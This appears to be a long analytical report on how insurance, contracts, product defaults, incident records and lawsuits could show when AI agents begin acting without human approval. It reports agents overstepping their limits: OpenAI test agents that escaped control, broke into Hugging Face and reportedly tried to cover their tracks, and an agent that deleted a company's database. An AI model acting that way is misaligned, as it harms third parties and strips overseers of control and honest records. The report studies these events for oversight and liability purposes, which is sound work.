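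Infosecurity Magazine concludes that a cyber policy becomes less likely to cover a loss as a company moves from AI that writes text to AI that carries out changes. This distinction comes closer to autonomy than anything in the ISO forms, but it doesn't measure supervision. An agent that deletes a database is carrying out a change whether or not an engineer approved it first.

Human approval could still affect who pays in such a case. A typical cyber policy covers losses from human error, according to Phillips. If an engineer approved the deletion, the company could say that the engineer had made a mistake. If the agent acted alone, the company might be unable to attribute the loss to either an attacker or human error. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that some in the industry were discussing exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed, and that some insurers might treat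 these as non-cyber events. As of August, insurers were only discussing such an exclusion, but it would be far more informative than CG 40 47, especially if its wording depended on whether a person had approved the decision.

### Whether anyone can price an agent's errors

To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how many consequential actions an agent will take, how often they will go wrong and how much each mistake will cost. Suppose a company's agent makes 100,000 payments a year, one in 10,000 goes to the wrong account, and the average loss is $20,000. The company can expect ten wrong payments and a loss of $200,000 a year. The insurer would charge somewhat more than that to cover its costs and the risk of higher losses than expected.

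The error rate is the hardest part to estimate. If one payment in 1,000 went wrong instead of one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $2 million. An insurer can usually narrow the range from past claims, but Reuters reports that there have been relatively few claims for AI-driven losses so far. Models also change quickly, so claims from one year may be a poor guide to the next. Testing of the kind Armilla does helps make up for the missing history, although a test can't reproduce everything an agent will encounter at a customer's company.

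Having many customers normally makes an insurer's losses more predictable, provided the losses are independent. An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year, can expect about 100 claims, or $10 million. In 95% of years there will be between about 80 and 120 claims, so the insurer can set aside about $12 million and seldom run short.

If instead all 10,000 customers use the same model, and a flaw in it affects either all of them or none, the average loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. Real customers would fall between these extremes, since they give their agents different tools and permissions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but can't price a failure in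 a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once, according to aicentral.

In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, judged generative AI against nine standard criteria for whether insurers can cover a risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright and was under strain on five more. Several companies were already selling cover, so failing a criterion evidently doesn't make a risk impossible to insure. Insurers can cap what they pay, exclude failures that affect many customers at once, or refuse certain uses. Some do all three, which leaves their cover narrow. A policy therefore shows that an insurer has priced part of the risk, and its limits and exclusions show roughly how large that part is.

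An insurer may exclude AI risk even if it can price it. According to Jones Day, insurers are introducing exclusions while trying to sell separate AI policies, and an insurer that wants to charge extra for AI cover has to take it out of the ordinary policy first. Lam argues that without exclusions, insurers might stop covering some customers entirely. This is plausible, though Verisk sells the exclusion forms and so benefits when insurers use them. Customers may also resist broad exclusions, because a competitor's policy without one is more attractive.

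### Premiums that depend on human approval

The most useful insurance evidence would be a premium or condition of cover that depends on whether a person approves an agent's actions. To set one, an insurer would have to define supervision in its documents, ask customers which kind they practice, and risk money on its judgment.

In the example of the 100,000 payments, suppose staff approve each payment and catch four in ten of the wrong ones. The expected loss falls from $200,000 to $120,000, so the insurer could reduce the premium by up to $80,000. If approving a payment takes one minute and staff cost $40 an hour, approval costs the company about $67,000 a year, so keeping people involved would save it money if the insurer made the full reduction.

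If the staff paid less attention and caught only 13.6% of wrong payments, the rate at which the testers in Anthropic's trial refused dangerous commands, approval would reduce the expected loss by only about $27,000 and would cost more than it saved. An outsider who knew the discount could estimate how effective the insurer believed human approval to be. If the discount shrank over several years, the insurer would probably have found that people caught less than it had thought, or that automated review had made them less necessary. A smaller discount would also give companies less reason to keep a person involved.

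A change in a policy's conditions would be easier to date than a discount. An insurer might agree to cover an agent's payments only if an employee approves every payment above $10,000. Raising that figure to $100,000 at the next renewal would be a clear step toward unsupervised operation, and removing the condition would be a larger one. The insured company would also have good reason to comply, because the insurer could examine its logs after a loss and refuse to pay. That is an advantage over a vendor's published terms, which customers can often ignore without anyone finding out.

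No premium or condition of this kind is widely known. The closest examples are in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, which reports that insurers have added underwriting questions about AI, lower limits for AI claims and special conditions. Any of these could include a question about human approval, and Armilla's review of a customer's risk management could easily include one. An insurer may already be using the answer to set prices in private quotations, but a question on an application form doesn't show that the answer affects the price.

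An analyst could measure how human approval affects premiums by asking several insurers to quote twice for the same company, with the same agent and number of payments, changing only whether a person approves them. Comparing the premiums of real companies would be less reliable, because careful companies with well-tested agents might be the first to give up human approval. Their premiums might then be lower than those of companies that still approve every payment, even if approval reduces losses.

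Once insurers offered both prices, the share of customers choosing the unsupervised one would be a valuable series. Weighting it by the number of actions each customer insured would make it more valuable, since a bank making a million payments matters more to the reference event than a shop making a hundred. Insured companies would be an unusual group, because most companies have no separate AI policy, but this would be one of the few sources in which an outsider with a financial interest in accuracy had checked how closely people supervise their agents.

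## Incidents and the legal cases that follow

Insurers have few past claims to help them price the risk of agents' mistakes, and until 2026 courts had seen almost no cases about such mistakes. That summer, AI developers disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems, and by November three lawsuits against OpenAI relied on these events. Incidents can be useful evidence about unsupervised agents because each one has a date and a consequence. But outsiders often learn of them months late, and their number depends on how much work agents do as well as on how closely people supervise it.

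### Incidents in tests and incidents at customers

The best-known incident happened during a test. From July 11 to 13, 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* puts the number at about 700, based on reports by METR and another research organization, Redwood Research.

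OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, nobody at OpenAI could have approved the agents' actions in advance. That would make the breach unusually clear evidence of unsupervised operation, because in most incidents outsiders can't tell whether a person approved an agent's actions.

But OpenAI had meant to confine these agents to a research environment, whereas a shop that lets an agent send refunds on its own has chosen to trust it with outside systems. California also alleges that OpenAI tests its models without safeguards that it includes in the released versions, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. All of this concerns work inside a laboratory, so it doesn't show how much autonomy customers gave released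 models. A bank using one, for example, could have required staff to approve every payment its agent made that weekend.

An incident at a customer is better evidence of ordinary practice. In April 2026, an agent deleted a database at PocketOS, a company that was using the agent in the normal course of business. But the deletion counts as unsupervised operation only if nobody approved it beforehand.

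Analysts should track incidents in developers' tests separately from incidents involving customers, because the two can change for different reasons. Test incidents may rise when a developer starts testing a more capable model, even if customers use agents exactly as before. If thousands of shops adopt agents, customer incidents may rise even while developers' tests become safer.

Sometimes nobody knows at first that an agent was involved in an incident. In May 2026, an attack forced RubyGems, a registry of software packages, to pause new sign-ups. Independent researchers later attributed the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI has said it is investigating, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A count of agent incidents would have missed the attack until then.

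### How long incidents stay hidden

The delay between an incident and its disclosure has two parts. The developer first has to discover what its agents did, and then tell the people affected or the public.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI) | July 11–13, 2026 | By Hugging Face before July 16; by OpenAI on July 20 | Breach on July 16; OpenAI's role in the week of July 20 | 5 days for the breach, under two weeks for OpenAI's role |
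| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 18 | By September 10 | Government told September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's test incident | May | By about September 19 | Confirmed about September 19 | About four months |

The Hugging Face breach became public fastest, probably because the victim noticed it. OpenAI still reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that its models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*). The other cases took close to three months or longer to become public. Incidents that no victim notices may stay hidden even longer, so the known cases probably understate the typical delay.

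Three of the discovery dates are only the latest possible dates. OpenAI could have found the Medicare incident in June and waited until September to report it, or found it on September 9 and reported it the next day. A developer that takes 83 days to notice what its agents did is hardly supervising them, while one that notices at once but keeps quiet may supervise them closely and still be slow to disclose. The time from incident to report is 84 days in both cases, so analysts should also ask developers for the discovery date.

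Because of these delays, incidents can become public out of order. Of the four cases in the table, the Hugging Face breach happened last but became public first. California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) describes it as the earliest known example of agents that escaped control, hacked another company and tried to cover their tracks. It may still be the earliest to fit that full description. But an analyst dating the first time a developer's agents broke into another organization would have said "July" on July 25 and "April" a week later, after Anthropic's disclosure.

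Delays also make recent months look quieter than they were. Suppose 12 incidents happen every month, and three of them become public in the same month and three more in each of the next three months. At the end of June, an analyst will know of 12 incidents from March, nine from April, six from May and three from June. A chart of these counts would show a steep decline even though the number of incidents per month hasn't changed. Given the delays in 2026, any count for the latest three or four months is provisional.

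### Why incident counts mislead

The number of incidents equals the amount of agent activity, or exposure, multiplied by the rate of incidents per action. Suppose agents in one sector take a million consequential actions in a month and cause 40 incidents per million. A year later, they take ten million actions in a month and cause ten incidents per million. The monthly number of incidents has risen from 40 to 100, even though each action is less likely to cause one.

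Disclosure distorts the public count further. If outsiders learn of a fifth of the first year's incidents and two-fifths of the second year's, the public count rises fivefold, from eight to 40, even though safety has improved fourfold.

Incident counts are also a poor guide to when a sector reaches the reference event, the point at which most actions become unsupervised. Suppose that agents take ten million actions a month and cause ten incidents per million unsupervised actions and four per million supervised ones. If 40% of the actions are unsupervised, the expected number of incidents is 64 a month. If the share rises to 60%, past the reference event, the expected number is 76. Two monthly counts of this size typically differ by about 12 through chance alone, so the increase would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

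Incident counts depend on who does the counting. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to KPBS, this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. An analyst who dated incidents by publication would have recorded a sudden increase in mid-November, when the state filed its suit, though the incidents had happened earlier and at various times.

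The figure also needs a definition. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have had no effect outside OpenAI. Others may have affected several organizations, since Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of organizations that its agents entered their systems. An analyst could count the Hugging Face breach as a single incident or count 700 agents. Either rule is defensible if applied consistently, but calculating a rate also requires the number of test runs.

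### What public databases record

Public incident databases cover AI in general. The AI Incident Database collects reports of alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news coverage. A faked video of a politician can appear in both, so a rise in their totals may have nothing to do with agents. Both also depend heavily on what journalists report, and neither records how many agent actions went well.

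The AI Incident Database can record supervision through a classification that CSET, a Georgetown University center, designed for it. The classification has three levels of autonomy. At the highest, a system operates with no person overseeing it. At the middle level, a person watches and can override the system, and at the lowest, a person decides whether to follow its suggestion. For dating the reference event, the middle level would usually also count as unsupervised, because the person can watch the system act without having approved the action.

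CSET has applied the classification to only part of the database, and news reports often omit the details it requires. Even complete labels would describe only the actions that went wrong. If 80% of recorded agent incidents involved no human approval, the share of all agent actions taken without approval could be far lower, because people prevent some incidents by refusing the action.

Developers could supply much of what the databases lack. At a Senate hearing on September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, called for companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators supported him. Painter also testified that agents now act so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible, and that companies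 rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. His testimony is more direct evidence of unsupervised operation than any incident count, but it is one expert's general judgment, with no estimate of the share of agent activity that goes unsupervised.

### How fast courts move

A lawsuit can begin as soon as a plaintiff finds a lawyer. A judge then often rules on whether the case may proceed. At this stage the judge usually assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling decides whether the law would offer a remedy, not what happened. A judgment on responsibility comes later, and many cases settle first.

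*Moffatt v. Air Canada* was a simple dispute and was resolved relatively quickly, but it still took 15 months from the chatbot's error to the decision. In November 2022, the airline's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot only returned text, so the case addressed a company's responsibility for its software but not the supervision of agents.

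*Mobley v. Workday* has moved much more slowly. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants, alleging that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed because Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. In May 2025, the judge gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 or over to join. By then the case was 27 months old, and the court had not yet decided whether Workday had discriminated.

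Mobley alleges that one rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that no person had reviewed his application. An analyst could learn more about supervision from a detail like this than from the fact that someone sued, and court filings are among the few places where it might appear.

The known cases give a rough timetable:

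| Step | Example | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to a private lawsuit | Nonprofit's suit over the Hugging Face breach | About 10 weeks |
| Disclosure to a state lawsuit | California's suit against OpenAI | About 17 weeks |
| Disclosure to a proposed federal law | AI Agent Accountability Act | About 10 weeks |
| Original event to a small-claims decision | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | 15 months |
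| Filing to a ruling that a case may proceed | *Mobley v. Workday* | 17 months |

### The suits against OpenAI

On September 29, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, in what appears to be the first suit over the Hugging Face breach. LASST argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It alleges that the company violated California's law against computer hacking, and wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

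California Political Review reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, acted after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. LASST was not a victim of the breach, but it claims it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to explain the breach to regulators and the public. OpenAI could therefore argue that LASST has no right to sue, and the first ruling might settle only that question.

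The date of this suit therefore depended on one lawyer's decision. If Whitmer had done nothing, a state would have filed first over the breach, and a count of private lawsuits would still have been zero. Victims of other incidents may stay silent because they want to keep working with the developer or avoid publicizing the damage.

Florida's suit poses a different dating problem. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, almost six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a case about ChatGPT, which OpenAI allegedly marketed to the public, including children, while concealing its risks. Uthmeier first raised agents in the case on September 28, when he asked for a temporary injunction and cited the Hugging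 Face breach and other incidents. An analyst who recorded this as a June lawsuit about agents would wrongly conclude that litigation over agents came before the breach.

Florida could respond quickly because the suit already existed. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on Friday, September 25, after incidents involving US government websites became public, and Uthmeier filed his motion the following Monday. He also argues for an easier test than the usual one. According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, he contends that the state has to show only that it is likely to win, without separately proving that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

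Most of the orders Florida wants concern children's access to ChatGPT, the data it collects and how OpenAI markets it, and have little to do with agents. The main exception would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards and approval from an independent third party, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). Even that order would not require a person to approve each action an agent takes.

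California brought the third suit on November 16. Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. He wants an injunction, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

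The penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. Counting each of 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack the same way would bring the total to $3.5 million. If the court instead counted misleading statements or the people who saw them, the total would not depend on the number of incidents. The size of a penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much agents did unsupervised.

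LASST's case and Florida's motion were apparently still pending in November, when California filed its claims. To hold a company negligent, a court generally has to find that it could have foreseen the harm, according to a *New York Times* article published by The Indian Express. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says this could be hard to show when a model behaves harmfully in a new way. Proving that a company intended the harm, as some criminal charges require, could be harder still.

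California argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. This argument should become easier to make after each publicized incident, since a developer can't easily claim to be surprised by behavior it has already reported. That alone may lead more plaintiffs to sue over agents in 2027, even if agents are supervised at least as closely as in 2026.

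### Official action before a judgment

Governments can act on agents long before a court decides who was responsible. News broke on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was investigating AI companies for possible harm to consumers. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. If so, the disclosure can't have started the inquiry, although an analyst who had only the publication date would probably assume it did.

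Stanciuc dates California's subpoena, a legal demand for information, to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October. Most likely, the state served the subpoena in September and announced it on October 1.

California had also changed the law before any of these suits. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the statute. LASST relies on this rule to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

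AB 316 removes one defense but doesn't make a company automatically liable. If an agent sends a supplier's payment to the wrong account, the supplier still has to prove the rest of its case, and the company can still dispute what caused the loss. LASST may have more difficulty because the rule concerns harm to the plaintiff, and LASST's harm is indirect. Both sides will probably argue over how far the statute helps LASST.

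AB 316 came more than six months before the Hugging Face breach, so legislators evidently did not need a prominent agent incident to foresee that companies might blame their AI. Air Canada had already tried a similar defense over its chatbot. The statute also applies whether or not a person approved the action. It could still lead companies to check what their agents do, since they can't blame the agent, but they have just as much reason to check a chatbot that gives customers wrong prices.

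Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. The bill would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). It had not become law by November 9, when Dickinson Wright described what would happen if it passed.

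The Hawley-Murphy bill would make an operator liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer.

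This wording leaves at least two questions for courts. Recklessness normally describes a person's state of mind, so it's unclear what a prosecutor would have to prove about an agent. "Reasonable safeguards" could mean human approval, but a developer might argue that a program catches more dangerous actions than people do, as Anthropic's classifier did in its trial. If courts accepted that argument, the law could make agents safer and still leave most of their actions unsupervised by people.

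Legislative proposals, like lawsuits, sometimes come before an incident. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted agents before the Hugging Face breach. He also wanted agents to operate like fiduciaries, who have a legal duty to act in another person's interest. A bill's announcement shows that a legislator thinks a subject deserves attention, but most bills never become law, so analysts should record the dates of announcement, passage and entry into force separately.

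### What legal dates can show

In 2026, filings followed disclosure within weeks, but *Moffatt* and *Mobley* suggest that judgments will take a year or more. By then, the agents they describe will usually be out of date. If the Hugging Face cases take as long as *Mobley* took to reach its first important ruling, a judge will decide in early 2028 whether LASST's suit may proceed. That ruling would be based on agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026, so an analyst who used it to date the shift would be about a year and a half late.

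Filings are much faster, but one event can lead to several. The Hugging Face breach contributed to LASST's suit, Florida's motion, a Senate hearing, the Hawley–Murphy bill and California's suit, all within seven weeks. These five count as one case because they show how lawyers and politicians reacted to the same breach.

Court filings and judgments don't measure how common unsupervised operation is. Suppose hospitals and retailers each use agents for a million consequential actions a month, and people supervise 90% of those actions in hospitals but only 10% in retail. If one agent in each sector causes a serious loss and both victims sue, the court records will show one lawsuit per sector despite the difference in supervision. The complaints might still reveal whether anyone approved the harmful actions, when the organizations discovered them and how many other actions their agents took.

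## The likely order of the indicators

Most people would probably expect the indicators to change in this order: developers' internal use of agents, product defaults, contracts, insurance, incidents and legal cases. The record from 2024 to 2026 is now long enough to compare this order with actual dates.

### The case for the intuitive order

The order rests on three premises:

- People with the best information move first. A developer's staff know a model's weaknesses before customers do, so they can stop approving each action sooner.
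- Those who would bear the loss move later. A bank has more to lose from a wrong payment than the vendor whose terms make the bank responsible for it.
- Slow institutions move last. An insurer has to file its wording and wait for renewals, and a court has to wait until someone sues.

If autonomy is a design decision, as *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues, a vendor can change it in a single release, whereas both sides must agree to change a negotiated contract.

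The premise about losses is the weakest. A company that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes may well wait before letting it act alone. But an insurer worried about the same mistakes has to act early, because an exclusion only helps if it is in the policy before the loss.

The premises also don't explain where incidents belong in the order, because incidents are unplanned. An agent can cause one within minutes of its first unsupervised action, long before anyone rewrites a contract or a policy.

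### The record in date order

The last column of this table shows whether each item depends on how closely a person supervises an agent.

| Date | Family | Event | Specific to supervision of agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Legal cases | A Canadian tribunal rules against Air Canada over its chatbot | No |
| March 2024 | Insurance | Coalition adds AI cover to its cyber policies | No |
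| July 2025 | Insurance | Verisk files three standard exclusions for generative AI | No |
| August–December 2025 | Internal use | Interventions per Claude Code session at Anthropic fall from 5.4 to 3.3 | Yes |
| By February 2026 | User settings | Experienced Claude Code users run over 40% of sessions with full auto-approval | Yes |
| April 2026 | Incidents | An agent deletes PocketOS's database | Only if nobody approved the deletion |
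| July 11–13, 2026 | Incidents | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | Yes |
| August 14, 2026 | Product defaults | Auto mode becomes Claude Code's default for individuals and teams | Yes |
| September 24–28, 2026 | Product defaults | Auto mode becomes the default for cloud customers | Yes |
| September 29, 2026 | Legal cases | A nonprofit sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach | Yes |
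| November 12, 2026 | Contracts | Anthropic requires human review of more decisions about people | Yes, but toward closer supervision |

The indicators did not first appear in the intuitive order. The chatbot ruling came two and a half years before Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August 2026. Affirmative AI insurance cover, the standard exclusions and a customer incident also came before that change.

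When five of the six families are compared two at a time, only three of the ten pairs follow the intuitive order: internal use came before defaults and incidents, and insurance came before incidents. A random order would get five right on average. The comparison leaves out contracts, which have no clear starting date because vendors were already limiting their liability for AI before agents became common.

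The indicators fit the intuitive order much better if only the items specific to supervision count. Insurance then drops out, because no insurer is publicly known to price supervision. The remaining four families make six pairs, and five of those pairs follow the intuitive order. The sixth does not, because the Hugging Face breach came a month before the new default.

This is still weak evidence, because a random order of four families would do at least as well one time in six, and an analyst who has already seen the dates may be too generous in deciding which items are "specific".

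### Why the first cases came early

A first case needs only one early adopter, and its date depends on what counts as a case. *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* (Lerner, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the first notices of affirmative AI cover had started to appear, two years after Coalition added such cover to its cyber policies. Lerner was probably thinking of other kinds of commercial insurance, so both dates are defensible, but affirmative cover came before the standard exclusions only if Coalition's addition counts.

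Several of the early signals also concern AI in general. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a member of the Civil Resolution Tribunal called the chatbot "just a part of Air Canada's website" and held that a static page would have made no difference. Air Canada would presumably also have lost if an employee had typed the wrong refund rule onto the site.

Counts of lawsuits have the same weakness. Insurance Journal cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025 and by 137% from 2024 to 2025. These figures imply that lawsuits had reached about four and a half times their 2021 level by 2024, before Anthropic released Claude Code. Patent, copyright and privacy-related claims each made up between 10% and 12% of the cases.

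Insurers and lawmakers also act on what they expect to happen. Insurers asked for the generative AI exclusion forms to deal with an emerging risk, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big "I", a trade association of insurance agents. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) described the forms alongside new exclusions for assault or battery and for human trafficking, which suggests a routine revision of standard wording more than alarm about agents. California's legislators likewise passed AB 316 before the Hugging Face breach.

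An indicator based on expectations can still be useful, as building permits are. But an exclusion for generative AI isn't tied to a particular use, the way a permit is for a particular building.

### A ranking by threshold dates

This ranking orders signals by the date they reach a threshold, not the date of the first case, and includes only signals specific to supervision. None of the six thresholds has a published date, so the ranking and the percentages are judgments based on the record so far, not findings from any source. Each confidence percentage is the chance that a threshold will take exactly the place listed in an ordinary field of office work. A random guess would be right about 17% of the time.

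| Place | Indicator | Threshold | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal use and experienced users' settings | Over half of the consequential actions by these people's agents take effect without a person's review | 70% |
| 2 | Defaults for individuals | Products with over half of individual users start without asking for approval | 60% |
| 3 | Incidents in ordinary use | Over half of customer incidents involve an action nobody approved | 40% |
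| 4 | Defaults and contract terms for enterprises | Settings and contracts covering over half of enterprise agent activity allow consequential actions without a person's approval | 40% |
| 5 | Insurance priced by supervision | Over half of the policies that cover agents' mistakes set a price or condition by whether a person approves actions | 55% |
| 6 | Settled case law | Appeal courts have ruled on responsibility for unapproved actions in places with over half of the sector's agent activity | 65% |

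**Internal use and experienced users' settings** will probably change first. In July 2026, two Anthropic employees told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode. That was several weeks before it became the default for any customers, so even outsiders had some warning. The two indicators share first place because the record doesn't show which group moved first. Some customers were running Claude Code with permission checks off before auto mode existed. This ranking is most likely to be wrong if an accident makes developers supervise their own agents more closely, as OpenAI did with its long-running model.

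A vendor can change the defaults for individuals without negotiating with anyone. But only Anthropic's change has a firm date, and the threshold depends on what other vendors do. They may keep their approval prompts, or Anthropic may restore its own after a serious accident.

**Incidents in ordinary use.** If unsupervised actions are riskier than supervised ones, they will cause most incidents before they make up most actions. The invented rates used earlier were ten incidents per million unsupervised actions and four per million supervised ones. At those rates, unsupervised actions cause half of all incidents once they make up 29% of actions, well before the reference event.

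Anthropic's own data suggest the opposite is possible. Among the flagged sessions Anthropic examined, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If those rates applied to actions generally, unsupervised actions would not cause half of all incidents until they made up about 72% of actions. This estimate is weak because flagged sessions are unusual, but it is a good reason for low confidence in the third-place ranking.

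**Defaults and contract terms for enterprises.** Anthropic had made auto mode available to all Claude Code users by July 10, 2026, but it became the default for cloud customers about six weeks later than for individuals. That gap is short enough that incidents could easily reach the threshold before or after both changes. Contract terms may take much longer to change, especially since Anthropic's latest policy requires human review of more decisions.

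The reference event probably falls near this fourth place, because businesses take most of the actions that affect customers' money and data. If so, the indicators in the first three places are leading and those in the last two are lagging.

**Insurance priced by supervision.** Experience with driverless cars suggests that insurers can take years to set prices even when they have good data. *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2023) compared liability claims against Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, with the insurer Swiss Re's figures for human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims and 0.78 property-damage claims per million miles, against 3.26 for human drivers. In December 2024, Waymo (2024) published a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles.

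Insurers still can't price autonomous vehicle coverage in a city from that city's crash record alone. They combine it with the average for all cities, and the classical formula gives the local record a weight of *w*/(*w* + *K*). Here *w* is the local exposure, such as miles driven, and *K* is large when chance explains more of the variation than real differences between cities do. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46 for four US metropolitan areas, using data on 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles.

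Suppose a city has four crashes per million miles and the average for all cities is six. If the insurer gives the city's own rate a weight of 0.3, it would base its price on 5.4 crashes per million miles. Jang also points out that each software release can change the risk, which makes older claims less informative. Insurers of agents have the same problem, and they also lack a reliable count of actions to use in place of miles.

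**Settled case law.** *Mobley v. Workday* took 17 months to reach a ruling that the case could proceed, and an appeal on who was responsible would take far longer. Case law could still come before insurance pricing, because insurers may want a leading case on how courts interpret AI exclusions before they price supervision in detail. Alana McMullin, the insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that there was no such case yet. Insurers may also decide never to price supervision in detail, in which case the fifth threshold would never be reached.

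### Regulated work and consumer software

Contracts and insurance may be conditions of deployment in regulated work, and would then come first. California wrote this into its rules for autonomous vehicles. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a manufacturer must show that it can pay $5 million in damages before it tests a vehicle on public roads. (The DMV is the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.)

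A manufacturer can meet the requirement by buying an insurance policy, posting a bond or insuring itself. To insure itself, it needs audited accounts that show a net worth of at least $5 million over three years. The rule therefore requires financial protection before the vehicle is used, without requiring any insurer to judge whether the vehicle is safe.

Contracts can have a similar effect in construction, where a project's owner, main contractor and subcontractors often have separate agreements about insurance. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* advises firms to check whether their liability policies now contain the generative AI exclusion, review owner contracts that assume the excluded risks are covered, and consider new wording for subcontracts. A contractor that follows this advice might have to renegotiate with an owner before letting an agent order materials on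 its own. The insurance change would come first, followed by the contract change and then the unsupervised orders.

These early changes only give permission, and agents may not act on it until much later, if at all. A hospital might get its insurer's consent for an agent to book follow-up appointments, then spend a year testing it with staff approving every booking. An analyst who counted the insurer's consent as the start of the shift would date it a year too early.

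In consumer software, the default setting may change before the other indicators do. People who install a shopping agent normally accept the vendor's terms without reading them and don't need an insurer's approval. If an update lets the agent place orders without asking, it may start acting unsupervised the same day. Even the vendor's internal use might not come first, because its staff may have no reason to use a shopping agent at work.

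The two patterns can exist within one company. A bank's programmers may accept a coding agent's new default while its lending department must still review every loan refusal. Analysts should therefore rank indicators separately for each type of action, since a single date for the whole bank would combine a change that has happened with one that may be years away.

### Driverless taxis in California

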